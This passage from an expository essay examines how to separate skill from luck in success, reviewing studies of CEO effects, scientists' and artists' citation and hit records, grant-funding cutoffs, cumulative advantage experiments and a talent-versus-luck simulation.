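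Random numbers produce a CEO effect because the average of a few of them is rarely exactly zero. If three of a chief executive's four years happen to have high numbers, the method attributes the high average to that person. *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance* (Quigley and Graffin, 2017) repeated the test on similar data, with 20,348 yearly results for 3,627 chief executives at 1,399 firms. The method therefore had to estimate 2,228 more averages for chief executives than for firms, which is 11% of the number of yearly results. The CEO effect in the random data was also 11%.

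Quigley and Graffin objected that Fitza had not used *adjusted R-squared*, a standard correction for the number of averages estimated. They also used a *multilevel model*, which estimates how much chief executives differ from one another overall instead of assuming each one's average is accurate.

| Method | CEO effect with real profits | CEO effect with random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance, uncorrected | 18.0% | 11.0% |
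| Adjusted R-squared | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Multilevel model | 21.8% | 0.1% |

They were right that Fitza subtracted too much. His random data was all noise, whereas noise made up only a little over half of the variance in Quigley and Graffin's real data. The CEO averages in the real data should therefore have picked up about 6 percentage points of noise, not 11.

But these corrections remove only luck that changes from year to year. Quigley and Graffin acknowledge that luck can also last for a chief executive's whole term. Mary Barra, for example, inherited a recall of faulty ignition switches when she took over General Motors, and another chief executive might inherit an excellent product. Quigley and Graffin argue that such events should cancel out, since luck can hide a chief executive's real effect as easily as exaggerate it. Luck does cancel out in an average, but the CEO effect is a variance,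 so luck that is independent of skill can only add to it. If lasting luck varied as much as skill, the measured effect would be twice what skill alone would produce.

Fitza (2017) argued in a reply, *How much do CEOs really matter?*, that the CEO effect is almost indistinguishable from luck under more realistic assumptions about chance, whichever method researchers use.

### Shuffling the chief executives

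Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, allowed for luck that lasts several years. They kept each company's results in their real order but shuffled the order of its chief executives, without changing the length of anyone's term. The real terms should match the results better than the shuffled ones if chief executives made a difference, but only about as well if the company had simply gone through good and bad periods.

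They applied the test to nearly 600 large American companies from about 1970 to 2015. For return on assets, chief executives' real terms in office explained 13.6% of the variance and the shuffled terms explained 14.7% on average. Only one of nine outcomes, company cash holdings, gave a statistically significant result. If the nine tests were independent and chief executives had no effect, there would still be a 37% chance of at least one such result.

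The same method found clear effects for coaches in American football, basketball, baseball and ice hockey, so it can detect differences between leaders. Berry and Fowler point out that the result for companies might mean that chief executives don't matter, or that companies choose and motivate them so well that most perform about equally. In the second case, chief executives could be highly skilled compared with other people, like the players in the golf league that kept only its best.

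Two later studies disagree about how much effect remains. Rönkkö, Maheshwaree and Schmidt (2023), in *The CEO effect and performance variation over time*, used a multilevel model that allows performance to carry over from year to year. They concluded that some recent estimates of a very large CEO effect were spurious, but they also rejected the claim that the effect is nearly indistinguishable from chance. *Revisiting the CEO Effect Through a Machine Learning Lens* found that, in 1,245 firms over 20 years, information about the chief executive did little to improve predictions for data not used to train the model. But the data contained only 1,779 chief executives, about 1.4 per firm, which made it hard to separate a chief executive's influence from the firm's.

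Chief executives probably differ in ways that affect profits, but by less than the 21.8% in the table suggests. That makes it hard to judge any one of them by results. Even among NFL coaches, where the differences are clear, Berry and Fowler found that no coach's first four seasons were good enough to rule out luck.

### Hospital stays and aptitude tests

Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, avoided the problem of comparing one chief executive's term with another's by studying what happened to companies when their chief executive was in hospital. The company and the chief executive stayed the same, and only the time the chief executive could spend at work changed. Using data on 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012, they found significant effects on profitability and investment. Hospital stays by other senior executives did not have similar effects.

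This is good evidence that chief executives do something useful, at least in the small and medium-sized companies the study covered, but it doesn't show that some are better than others. A football team would suffer if its goalkeeper left the field, even if every goalkeeper in the league were equally good.

In *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018) linked records on nearly all male chief executives of Swedish companies to measures of the men's cognitive ability, noncognitive ability and height at age 18. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 5% of the population on a combination of the three traits. Chief executives differed most from men in other highly skilled professions in their noncognitive scores.

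These men were clearly above average, but about one man in twenty scored at least as well as their median, and very few men run a large company. In an earlier version of the study, Adams and colleagues placed the same group in the top 0.2% for pay and estimated that the traits explained less than a quarter of their pay premium over the population. The rest isn't necessarily luck, because tests at 18 cannot measure what someone later learns about running a business, and a man's education and family connections may also have helped him reach the top.

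A good chief executive may also be good only for certain companies. *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance* classified chief executives by their behavior at work and found that firms that hired the type it calls "leaders" performed better. But it attributed the differences in productivity to mismatches between chief executives and firms, not to leaders being better for every firm. It also found that a new chief executive took three years to make a difference. Someone who succeeds at one company may therefore have real skill that would be of little use at another, and their first few years at the new company would not show whether the skill was useful there.

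### What does a second success add?

We can use Gompers and colleagues' figures to estimate roughly how much we should learn from a founder's record. Suppose each founder has a fixed chance of success, and these chances follow a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1. If we choose the curve that gives a 30% chance of success after one success and 22% after one failure, we get the following estimates for founders who receive funding again.

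| Record so far | Estimated chance that the next company succeeds |
|---|---|
| No previous companies | 24% |
| One success | 30% |
| Two successes | 36% |
| One success and one failure | 28% |
| Two failures | 20% |

By this estimate, a second success is almost as informative as the first, but a founder with two successes is still more likely to fail than succeed next time. The table also attributes all persistence to skill. If some of it comes from reputation, the increases due to skill are smaller.

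The table counts any company that went public as a success, whether it was modest or became one of the most valuable in the world. An enormous success is probably stronger evidence of skill than a modest one, but not in proportion to its size. The largest fortunes depend partly on how big a market turns out to be and on whether a strong rival appears. If luck of this kind has a heavier tail than skill, a larger fortune beyond some point adds little evidence of the founder's skill.

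One enormous success is still good evidence that a founder is more capable than most people, since building a large company usually involves raising money, hiring well and making many decisions that could have ruined it. Such a success is much weaker evidence that the founder is more capable than others who received venture capital in the same industry and year.

A second success is most informative if it owes little to the first. A founder who builds another large company in an unrelated industry, with different colleagues and ordinary funding, provides nearly independent evidence of skill. The second success adds less if the company depends on the first one's customers, or on investors who would back anything the founder started. A failure the second time is weak evidence that the first success was luck. In the table, it lowers the estimate only from 30% to 28%.

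## Do repeated hits in science and the arts show talent?

Scientists and artists usually leave longer records than founders. A physicist may publish a hundred papers, and anyone can count how often other papers cite each one. Researchers have used such counts to study whether hits occur at random and whether the same people keep producing them.

### The random-impact rule

*Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) studied 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years. It measured a paper's impact by its citations in the first ten years. Each physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first they published, the last or any in between. Sinatra and colleagues call this the *random-impact rule*. For example, Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, while John Fenn won one for work he published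 late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire.

Physicists are more likely to have their biggest hit at some ages than at others because they publish more papers in some years, and each paper is another chance of a hit. When the researchers shuffled the citation counts among each physicist's papers, the ages at which the biggest hits came hardly changed.

This rule compares works by the same person, so it can't show whether people differ, and it doesn't mean that success is luck. Suppose one novelist's books each sell a random number of copies between 1,000 and 10,000, and another's between 100,000 and a million. Both careers follow the rule, though the second novelist's worst book outsells the first's best. The rule suggests that a scientist's typical impact changes little over a career, which is surprising if practice helps. However, the study left out people who gave up science early.

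Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, found an exception among 12,611 academics at American universities who had won tenure, a permanent post that usually follows several years on probation. These academics' most-cited papers tended to come before tenure, while comparison groups outside the tenure system followed the rule. The researchers suggest that the pressure to win tenure brings out people's best work. Selection could produce the same pattern, because universities give tenure partly to people whose early papers did well. Some of those people were lucky, and their later papers would regress to the mean even if they worked just as hard.

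### The Q-model

Sinatra and colleagues found that physicists' careers did not fit a model in which every paper has the same chance of becoming a hit, whoever writes it, and only scientists who publish more can expect bigger hits. The most prolific physicists had bigger hits than their number of papers could explain, and physicists with equally many papers differed greatly in how often other papers cited their work.

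They therefore gave each scientist a personal factor, $Q$, which stays the same throughout the career. The impact $c$ of a paper is this factor multiplied by a random draw $p$, which comes from the same distribution for everyone:

$$c = Q \times p$$

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

$$\log c = \log Q + \log p$$

This is the equation outcome = skill + luck, with each term on a logarithmic scale. Citation counts are heavy-tailed, but their logarithms roughly follow a bell curve, so we can use reliability and Kelley's formula as before.

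To estimate a scientist's $Q$, the researchers average the logarithms of the impacts of that scientist's papers and subtract a constant. This limits the effect of any single hit, so a high $Q$ requires many successful papers. If a scientist has ten papers with 20 citations each, and one had 2,000 instead, the ordinary average would rise from 20 to 218, but the average based on logarithms would rise only to about 32.

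Three physicists with about 100 papers each had $Q$ values of 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49. According to the model, the most cited of a scientist's 100 papers should get about 30 citations if the scientist's $Q$ is 1.2, and about 250 if it is 10.

The best evidence that $Q$ reflects something lasting comes from 823 physicists with at least 50 papers. Sinatra and colleagues estimated each physicist's $Q$ twice, once from the first half of their papers and once from the second. For 95% of them, the two estimates differed by no more than chance would produce if $Q$ never changed.

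### Is a hit half luck?

*Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) applied the model to 28 creative fields. Its data covered about 800,000 people in film, 380,000 musicians, 2.1 million authors and 1.2 million scientists, though it analysed only the more productive people. It measured impact by counting online ratings for films and books, plays for songs, and citations for papers.

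The *randomness index* is luck's share of the variance in the logarithm of impact, which equals one minus the reliability of a single work. It was slightly more than half in every field, ranging from 0.507 in classical music and hip-hop to 0.555 in astronomy, with scriptwriters at 0.528 and book authors at 0.546.

Janosov and colleagues suggest reasons for some of the differences between fields, such as the importance of training in classical music. But these differences are much smaller than the gap between the two studies' estimates for physics. The earlier study estimated a variance of 0.93 for luck and 0.21 for $Q$, which makes luck's share 82%. The later study's figures for physicists give 54%. The studies used different databases and different rules for whom to include, so a ranking of fields based on gaps of one or two percentage points means little.

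Who is included in the comparison matters here too. Janosov and colleagues included only authors with at least 50 books, musicians with at least 80 songs, and scientists and most film-makers with at least 10 works. This excludes novelists with three books, among whom luck's share might be quite different.

Their comparison of two film directors shows both the use and the weakness of $Q$. Christopher Nolan has the highest $Q$ of any director, 1719.3, because many of his films, including *Inception* and *Interstellar*, had a high impact. Michael Curtiz, who directed *Casablanca*, has a $Q$ of only 4.8, so under the model *Casablanca* was an extremely lucky draw. But impact here means the number of ratings on the film website IMDb, and Curtiz died in 1962, long before the site existed. Few people now rate ordinary films of the 1930s, however popular they once were. Comparing Curtiz with directors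 of his own generation would be fairer.

The two scores also raise doubts about the fitted variances. Nolan's $Q$ is 358 times Curtiz's, a gap of nine standard deviations on the curve that Janosov and colleagues fitted to directors. That gap would make Curtiz one of the lowest-ranked directors, though they call his $Q$ modest. The real spread among directors is probably wider than the fitted one, so "about half luck" is only a rough estimate.

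Even if luck accounts for half of the variance between single works, a long career can be very informative about ability. The table shows the results of applying the formula for repeated trials to both estimates of luck's share. For someone whose works average five times the typical impact, it also shows the best estimate of $Q$ compared with a typical person in the field.

| Number of works | Reliability if luck is 50% | Estimated $Q$ | Reliability if luck is 82% | Estimated $Q$ |
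|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.2 times typical | 0.18 | 1.3 times typical |
| 5 | 0.83 | 3.8 | 0.53 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 4.3 | 0.69 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 4.6 | 0.82 | 3.7 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 4.8 | 0.92 | 4.4 |

One hit is weak evidence of a high $Q$, especially with the earlier study's figures, but twenty works that do well on average are strong evidence. The table assumes that luck in one work is independent of luck in the next, which is often false.

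### Hot streaks

In *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017) found that people's best works cluster together, whereas they would be scattered through a career if $Q$ were constant and each draw independent. They studied 3,480 artists, 6,233 film directors and 20,040 scientists, measuring success by auction prices, IMDb ratings and citations. Each person's biggest hit was equally likely to come at any point in their career, but their two biggest were about one and a half times as likely to come back to back as they would be by chance.

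These findings are compatible. If someone has one especially good period and it begins at a random point in their career, their biggest hit will probably fall within that period, and so will also come at a random point.

Liu and colleagues modelled a hot streak as a period in which a person's typical impact rises to a higher level and then drops back. They found at least one streak in the careers of 91% of artists, 82% of directors and 90% of scientists. Most of these people had only one, and it typically lasted about four to six years. People produced no more works than usual during a streak, but those works had more impact.

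In *Mid-career pitfall of consecutive success in science* (2024), Higashide, Miura and colleagues confirmed the clustering in the records of 100,000 scientists, but they doubt that nine in ten have a hot streak. The earlier method first smooths each record by averaging neighbouring works, usually over a window of a tenth of the career. One outstanding paper raises every average that includes it, so it can look like a run of good papers. When Higashide and colleagues fitted the model to unsmoothed records, in what they call an incomplete replication, only about 30% of scientists had a streak.

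They also looked directly for streaks, defined as five consecutive papers with at least three from the scientist's own top tenth. These streaks were more common near the start and end of a career than in the middle. In 65% of them, the scientist had written at least three of the five papers with the same co-author, and about 40% involved a team of ten or more. Some streaks may therefore come from a good partnership or a single large project that led to several papers.

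In *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021) looked at what people were doing when their streaks began. They used software to sort paintings and films by style and papers by topic. People tended to try a variety of styles or topics before a streak and to concentrate on fewer once it began. A streak was 14% to 21% more likely than usual to begin when a period of variety was followed by a period of focus, and less likely than usual when either occurred without the other.

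This might mean that people do better work when they experiment widely and then focus on their best idea. But success could also cause the focus. A painter whose drip paintings suddenly sell has a good reason to paint more of them, and a scientist with a famous result will get money to pursue it.

As in basketball, hot streaks make a short run of hits weaker evidence of lasting ability, whatever causes the streaks. The evidence is especially weak when the same team produced all the hits.

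### Popularity or quality?

M. V. Simkin, who co-wrote the study of German fighter pilots, accepts that some people have hits repeatedly but doubts that their work is better. In *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality* (2020), he cites figures from the supplement to Janosov and colleagues' paper. For books, the correlation between the number of ratings and the average rating was only 0.022, and for films, the correlation between the number of ratings and critics' scores was 0.15. Simkin also calculated a correlation of about 0.19 between having a very high $Q$ and winning a Nobel Prize. He concludes that any ability behind a high $Q$ is more likely to be a talent for marketing.

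The figures for books and films are weak evidence because they compare single works, whereas $Q$ describes a whole career. An average rating is also a poor measure of quality, because readers choose what to read. People who rate an obscure collection of poems have usually sought it out or know the poet, while a bestseller also reaches many people who wouldn't normally like that kind of book. The correlation could therefore be near zero even if popular books were better. This weakens Simkin's evidence but doesn't show that popular books are better.

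The Nobel figure depends heavily on Simkin's choice of statistic. He estimated from published graphs that the sample of physicists contained 25 winners and about 2,890 others. The 25 physicists with the highest $Q$ included 5 winners and 20 others. A winner was therefore about 29 times as likely as a non-winner to be in the top 25. This likelihood ratio makes a place in the top 25 strong evidence that a physicist has won the prize, raising the odds from about 1:116 to 1:4.

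The correlation is low mainly because the prize is rare, as one of Simkin's own examples shows. The 759 physicists with the highest $Q$ included all 25 winners and about a quarter of the non-winners, which gives a correlation of 0.16. If the sample had contained only 28 non-winners, with the same proportion of them in the high-$Q$ group, the correlation would have been 0.77, even though $Q$ would have separated winners from non-winners no better.

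Simkin thinks correlation is the better measure because it reflects this difference. That makes sense for picking out Nobel winners, since most physicists with a high $Q$ have not won. But to find out whether $Q$ is evidence of quality at all, we should use the likelihood ratio. Many excellent physicists never win, so the 20 others in the top 25 are not necessarily mistakes. However, prize committees may be more likely to notice scientists who are already famous, so the prize is not a fully independent check.

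Simkin's other evidence comes from tests in which judges did not know who had made the work. In the 1920s the Cambridge lecturer I. A. Richards gave students 13 poems without the poets' names, and the more famous poets got worse ratings. But 13 poems is a small sample, and Simkin admits that Richards may have chosen weak poems by famous poets and strong ones by unknown poets. In another test, someone retyped a prize-winning novel and sent it under a false name to 14 publishers and 13 agents, who all rejected it. This suggests that publishers and agents are bad at recognising quality in an unknown writer's manuscript, but it doesn't show that the novel was no better than others they rejected.

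In Northeastern University's *New study*, Sinatra describes $Q$ as a measure of how the scientific community perceives someone's output, which may also reflect the person's institution, location and gender. She does not claim that it measures quality. A novelist who is unusually good at finding readers, and could do it again with the next book, is skilled at that in the sense used here, but someone looking for the best writer needs other evidence.

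Repeated hits might occur without differences in ability. Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, simulated 1,000 equally talented scientists with 25 papers each. Most citations were copied from earlier ones, and scientists whose papers already had more citations were more likely to gain new ones this way. In over half of the runs, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most-cited papers. If citations were purely random, the chance of that would be about 0.2%.

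The simulation shows that a few people can have several hits each without being more talented. But every scientist in it publishes all their papers at the start, so it can't explain why $Q$ stays stable over decades. If reputation grew throughout a career and strongly affected citations, later papers should do better than earlier ones, contrary to the random-impact rule. An advantage from the beginning of a career, such as a place at a famous university, would fit the rule and look exactly like a high $Q$.

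### Careers in open-source software

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, tested the same ideas on programmers who publish code for others to use. They used 2015 to 2025 data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They counted each person's contribution to one project as a work, and measured its impact by how many other software packages came to depend on the project. About 908,000 people had contributed to projects whose impact they could measure this way. Their main analysis used about 14,000 longer careers, and they held back a similar number to check the results.

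The random-impact rule, that every work in a career is equally likely to be the biggest hit, nearly held. Under the rule, the biggest hit would have come on average 56.2% of the way through the sequence of works. (This is above 50% because the first of five works, for example, counts as 20% of the way through.) The actual average was 54.8%, so hits came slightly early, especially in long careers, perhaps because early works have had more chance to attract attention.

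Ibrahim and Zaki then asked why some people's works consistently do better than others'. A lasting personal factor would make works similar however far apart they came in a career, while momentum from a recent success would fade. They therefore fitted the correlation between works $k$ places apart with

$$r(k) = A + B\rho^k$$

where $A$ is the lasting part and $B\rho^k$ is the part that fades. They estimated $A$ at 0.25, meaning that a stable personal factor accounts for a quarter of the variance in impact. They also concluded that this factor explains only about a fifth of the persistence and that momentum explains the rest.

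The second conclusion looks doubtful. It compares $A$ with $A + B$, which would have to be about 1.3, though no correlation can exceed 1. $A + B$ is the formula's value for works zero places apart, a value that can't be observed. For works at least one place apart, Ibrahim and Zaki themselves note that the lasting part dominates. When they left out a period with missing records, the estimate of a fifth also rose to 35% in one half of the data and 100% in the other.

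A simpler test avoids this problem. It divides each person's works at random into two halves and compares the average impact of each half. The correlation between the halves was 0.29 among people with at least three works and 0.53 among those with at least ten. Some contributors do have more impact than others over many projects, but identifying them takes a fairly long record.

Ibrahim and Zaki give three reasons for not calling this personal factor ability. Sinatra and colleagues had acknowledged that $Q$ might reflect education or institution, and that their mathematics would be the same if it did. Experiments with artificial music markets have shown that social influence can weaken the link between success and quality. Simkin had argued that $Q$ reflects promotion more than the quality of the work. Other research on GitHub supports their caution, since whether a project accepts someone's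 code depends partly on the person's apparent gender and country. Ibrahim and Zaki therefore call the factor positional advantage, which they say combines skill with visibility and standing on the site. Skill may still matter, but download and dependency records can't separate it from visibility and standing.

They also tested whether generative AI had changed who succeeds by comparing the same 421 people before 2020 and after the start of 2023. AI coding tools might help weaker programmers catch up, or might help the leading ones most. The stable personal factor's share of the variance rose from 0.29 to 0.38, but it had also risen by 0.06 in an earlier group who had simply spent more time on the site. In a direct comparison, the estimated extra change in the AI period was +0.035, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.22 to +0.23.

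The study therefore found no detectable effect of generative AI, but it could easily have missed a large one, since a change of 0.2 would be more than half the original share. It also compared two periods without identifying who used AI, and included only people who were active in both. Its data end in September 2025, so they don't capture the effects of more recent coding tools.

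## What if early luck causes later success?

The golf league could measure reliability with a second round because luck in one round was unrelated to luck in the next. But suppose the league had given the first-round leaders better clubs for the second round. They would tend to lead again even if all the players had started with equal skill, and the correlation between the rounds would look like a difference in skill.

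*Cumulative advantage* is a process in which early success itself raises the chance of later success. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described it in science, where he thought famous researchers got more credit than unknown ones for similar work. He called it the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew that promises more to those who already have. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, explain the theory with two equally talented young scholars, only one of whom wins an award. The award brings money and status, which make the winner's next success more likely, and the gap between the two scholars keeps growing.

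The winner's advantage may last for decades, but it isn't skill in the sense used here, because a scholar with a prize and a laboratory no longer faces the same task as when she started. To find out how much of her record came from skill, we would have to see how she did if she started again without the prize or the laboratory.

### An urn without skill

*Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* (Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt, 2025) illustrates the problem with a classic model called the Pólya urn. The urn starts with one black ball and one red ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it along with another of the same colour. Drawing a black ball represents a success.

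The chance of success on the first draw is 1/2. After one success, two of the urn's three balls are black, so the chance is 2/3, and after two successes it is 3/4. The probability of three successes in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, twice the probability of three heads from a fair coin. The table shows the expected results if 1,200 people each draw three times from their own urn.

| Successes in three tries | People, if all toss coins | People, if all draw from urns | Chance of success on the next draw from the urn |
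|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 150 | 300 | 80% |
| 2 | 450 | 300 | 60% |
| 1 | 450 | 300 | 40% |
| 0 | 150 | 300 | 20% |

Everyone starts with the same urn, but those who win the first draw win the second twice as often as those who lose it. The correlation between the two draws is 1/3. A researcher who assumed that luck in one draw was independent of luck in the other would report a reliability of 0.33 for a game that involves no skill.

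Now suppose instead that people differ in ability. Each has a fixed chance of success, spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the group, and no success affects the next. This group would produce the same table. Every sequence of successes and failures has the same probability in both cases, so no statistical test of the records could tell them apart. Both models also give someone with three successes in three tries an 80% chance on the next. The predictions differ only if that person starts again, when the chance drops to 50% with a new urn but stays at 80% with a fixed ability.

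Gelastopoulos and colleagues prove that, for any set of records over time, some model in which everyone starts out equal fits exactly as well as one with fixed differences between people. They built an equal-start version of the Q-model of scientific careers. In this version, the expected impact of a scientist's next paper (on a logarithmic scale) is an average of the field's mean and the impact of the scientist's earlier papers, weighted by Kelley's formula. The same average is our best guess about the scientist in the Q-model, but here it causes the next paper to do well or badly. A scientist's $Q$ can therefore look stable for decades even if it began as luck. Average impact doesn't rise over a career in the equal-start version either, because the unlucky starters lose as much as the lucky ones gain.

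The twin looks contrived, because it gives a paper from twenty years ago as much influence as one from last month, and its random element has to shrink at one particular rate. Gelastopoulos and colleagues reply, fairly, that simplicity is no reason to prefer the Q-model, because real careers don't fit it exactly. Well-cited papers bunch together more than it allows. But their theorem guarantees only that a model without skill differences exists, and in many fields such a model would be absurd. In running, for example, earlier wins don't change how a stopwatch times the next race. The model is more plausible for research grants, because the people who judge applications can often see the applicant's earlier prizes.

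To separate skill from early luck, researchers can measure traits that people had before their careers began, as the Nordic armies did with their ability tests. They can also find successes that came at random and see what happened next.

### The same songs in eight worlds

Researchers can't rerun a career to see how much early luck mattered, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts were able to run several copies of the same music market. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) describes their two experiments, now known as Music Lab, with 14,341 participants, mostly from a website for teenagers. Participants saw a list of 48 songs by unknown bands and could listen to, rate and download any of them. One group chose independently, seeing only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds",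 where they could also see how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song.

Every song started with no downloads in every world, and the visitors to each world differed only by chance. If quality alone decided success, a song's success should have varied about as much between worlds as between random halves of the independent group, but it varied more. Success was also more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, with bigger hits and bigger failures. Both effects were larger in the second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid.

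A song's average success across the eight worlds corresponds to skill, and its departure from that average in any one world to luck. Real record companies see only one world. Songs that become popular early in that world attract more listeners because they are already popular, so their lead can last and look like proof of quality.

### Success handed out at random

Arnout van de Rijt and three colleagues tried a more direct method in 2014 by giving people successes on real websites. Healy (2014) describes the experiments in *success breeds success up to a point*. On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, the researchers picked 200 new projects that had no backers and donated to a random half. Other people later gave money to 70% of the projects the researchers had supported, compared with 39% of the rest.

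An observer who didn't know about the gifts would probably have concluded that the projects with early backers were better. The gap between 39% and 70% corresponds to a reliability of about 0.31 by the golf league's test, and all of it came from the researchers' random choice.

They found similar effects elsewhere. Product reviews that the researchers rated "very helpful" collected 14.9 positive ratings from others in two weeks, compared with 11.4 for the rest. Wikipedia editors who received an award from them later got more awards from fellow editors. Adding a dozen signatures had no significant effect in an experiment with 200 online petitions, but van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues repeated it with 400 petitions and a wider range of added signatures, and found that the more signatures they added, the more people signed.

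Publicity can also help a career. In *Social media promotion improves job market outcomes*, researchers promoted young economists' papers on Twitter during the 2022–23 hiring season and report that this helped the candidates.

### Just above and just below the line

Researchers can rarely assign early success at random, but a strict cutoff does something similar. Suppose a panel scores grant applications with a reliability of 0.5 and funds the top fifth. The funded applicants will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations better than the rest, so their later success might come from skill. But two applicants whose scores differ by a tenth of a standard deviation should differ in quality by only about 0.07 standard deviations. If the cutoff falls between them, luck has largely decided which one gets the money. Comparing many such pairs, a method called a *regression discontinuity design*,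 removes even unmeasured differences in skill.

Bol and colleagues studied a Dutch programme that gives recent PhDs grants of €250,000. They compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

| What happened later | Narrow losers | Narrow winners |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for the mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won the mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Were full professors by 2018 | 19% | 28% |

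After eight years, the narrow winners had received about €180,000 more in further grants than the narrow losers, not counting the first grant. But their publications and citations showed no jump at the cutoff. The first grant seems to have helped them win more funding without making their research measurably more influential.

Part of the gap arose because some losers stopped trying. Among those who applied for the mid-career grant, about 44% of narrow winners and 25% of narrow losers succeeded. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, about 15% would have won, so discouragement explains roughly a third of the gap. The rest could come from the prestige of the first grant, or from the time it gave winners to write a better proposal.

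Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, found a similar pattern among 814 British medical researchers. Winners of an early grant later received more funding but did not publish more or attract more citations overall, though women who won were cited more than women who lost. Stavropoulou and Viney weighted the applicants so that winners and losers matched in age, earlier funding, citations and other recorded traits. This method is weaker than comparing applicants just above and below a funding cutoff, because the panel may have noticed strengths that were not recorded.

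The Dutch effect may be unusually large. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* (Traag, Brady and colleagues, 2025) examined 109,624 applications to six funders in Europe and North America. Among applicants close to the funding line, 20% of winners and 18% of losers received a later grant, and the study estimated a probability of about 9% that winning gave no advantage. The results varied greatly between funders. In Luxembourg, 46% of narrow winners and 14% of narrow losers received a later grant, but at Canada's national health funder, 38% of narrow winners and 50% of narrow losers did. The overall advantage came mainly from winners applying more often, with no consistent sign that reviewers scored them higher. Most of these funders had no strict cutoff, so the researchers had to estimate where the line was, which makes their comparison less reliable than the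 Dutch one.

### Can an early failure help?

Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) seemingly reached the opposite conclusion. They compared young scientists who narrowly won grants from the US National Institutes of Health with those who narrowly missed them. Those who missed out but persevered went on to write more influential papers than the winners. They suggested that failure had made these scientists stronger.

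The narrow losers may have done better later because the weaker scientists among them gave up. To allow for this, Wang, Jones and Wang removed the least successful winners until the two groups had equal dropout rates. Traag and colleagues showed why that may not be enough. For example, 20 of 100 narrow winners might apply again regardless of their record, while only the ten most cited of 100 narrow losers do. Removing the ten least cited of the returning winners leaves the best ten of a random 20. The losers are the best ten of 100, so they will still look better even if they learned nothing from failing.

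In Traag and colleagues' own data, narrow losers who applied again had meanwhile published papers cited 6.35 times as often as the average for their field and year, compared with 3.90 times for winners who applied again. But the difference disappeared when the researchers included everyone, whether or not they applied again. A reviewer also noted that the effect seemed to come from one of the six funders. Selection therefore explains the result better than a benefit from failing does, though a few people may well have learned something from failing.

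### Birthdays and bad years

Youth sport has age cutoffs too. If a hockey league groups children by calendar year, a boy born on 1 January plays against boys almost a year younger, while one born a day earlier is the youngest in his group. At nine or ten, a year makes a large difference in size and coordination. Coaches pick the bigger boys for the best teams, where they get more ice time and better training. The psychologist Roger Barnsley and colleagues reported in 1985 that elite Canadian junior hockey had far more players born in the first three months of the year than in the last three, and later researchers found similar patterns in other sports.

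The extra training that January boys get through early luck makes them better players, so by the age of 20 their advantage is skill. The birth-month effect shows that some equally promising children never received the training, not that professional players are ordinary people who got lucky. It also means that a boy born in December who makes the same team at ten has probably shown more promise than his older teammates.

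*Talent vs Luck* (Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda, 2018) cites research in which people's month of birth affected their chance of becoming a chief executive.

The year someone starts work is another accident with lasting effects. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012) found that Canadian men who left college in a typical recession earned about 9% less at first than they would have otherwise. The loss halved within five years and disappeared after about ten, as graduates moved to better employers, whereas an early disadvantage in the urn would have been permanent. The most able graduates recovered fastest.

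### A simulation of talent and luck

Many people know the argument that luck matters more than talent from the simulation that Pluchino and colleagues published. It follows 1,000 imaginary people from the age of 20 to 60 under these rules:

1. Each person has a fixed talent between 0 and 1. Talent follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1.
2. Everyone starts with 10 units of capital and stays at one random spot on a square map.
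3. The map also contains 500 moving points, half of them lucky events and half unlucky. Every six months each point moves a short distance in a random direction.
4. If a lucky point comes close to a person, their capital doubles with a probability equal to their talent. Otherwise nothing happens.
5. If an unlucky point comes close, their capital halves, whatever their talent.

In a typical run, the 20 richest people ended with 44% of all the capital. The richest person had a talent of 0.61 and finished with 2,560 units of capital, while the most talented person, at 0.89, finished with 0.625 units. Over 10,000 runs, the richest person's talent averaged 0.667.

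The extreme inequality comes from the choice to double and halve. A person with eight more doublings than halvings finishes with 2,560 units. If each lucky event had added 10 units instead, the same person would have finished with about 90.

The small role of talent follows from the other rules. The average person encountered only 1.35 lucky events in 40 years, so someone with a talent of 0.7 would get about 0.14 more doublings than someone with 0.6. Chance typically moves the balance of doublings and halvings by about two. These figures imply that talent accounts for less than 1% of the variance in that balance. The simulation can't show that talent matters little in real careers, because its rules determined how much talent would matter.

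If everyone met exactly 30 lucky and 30 unlucky events and nothing else changed, talent would account for about 57% of the variance, and the richest person's talent would average more than 0.8. Talent would matter even more if it helped people avoid unlucky events, but the rules don't allow that.

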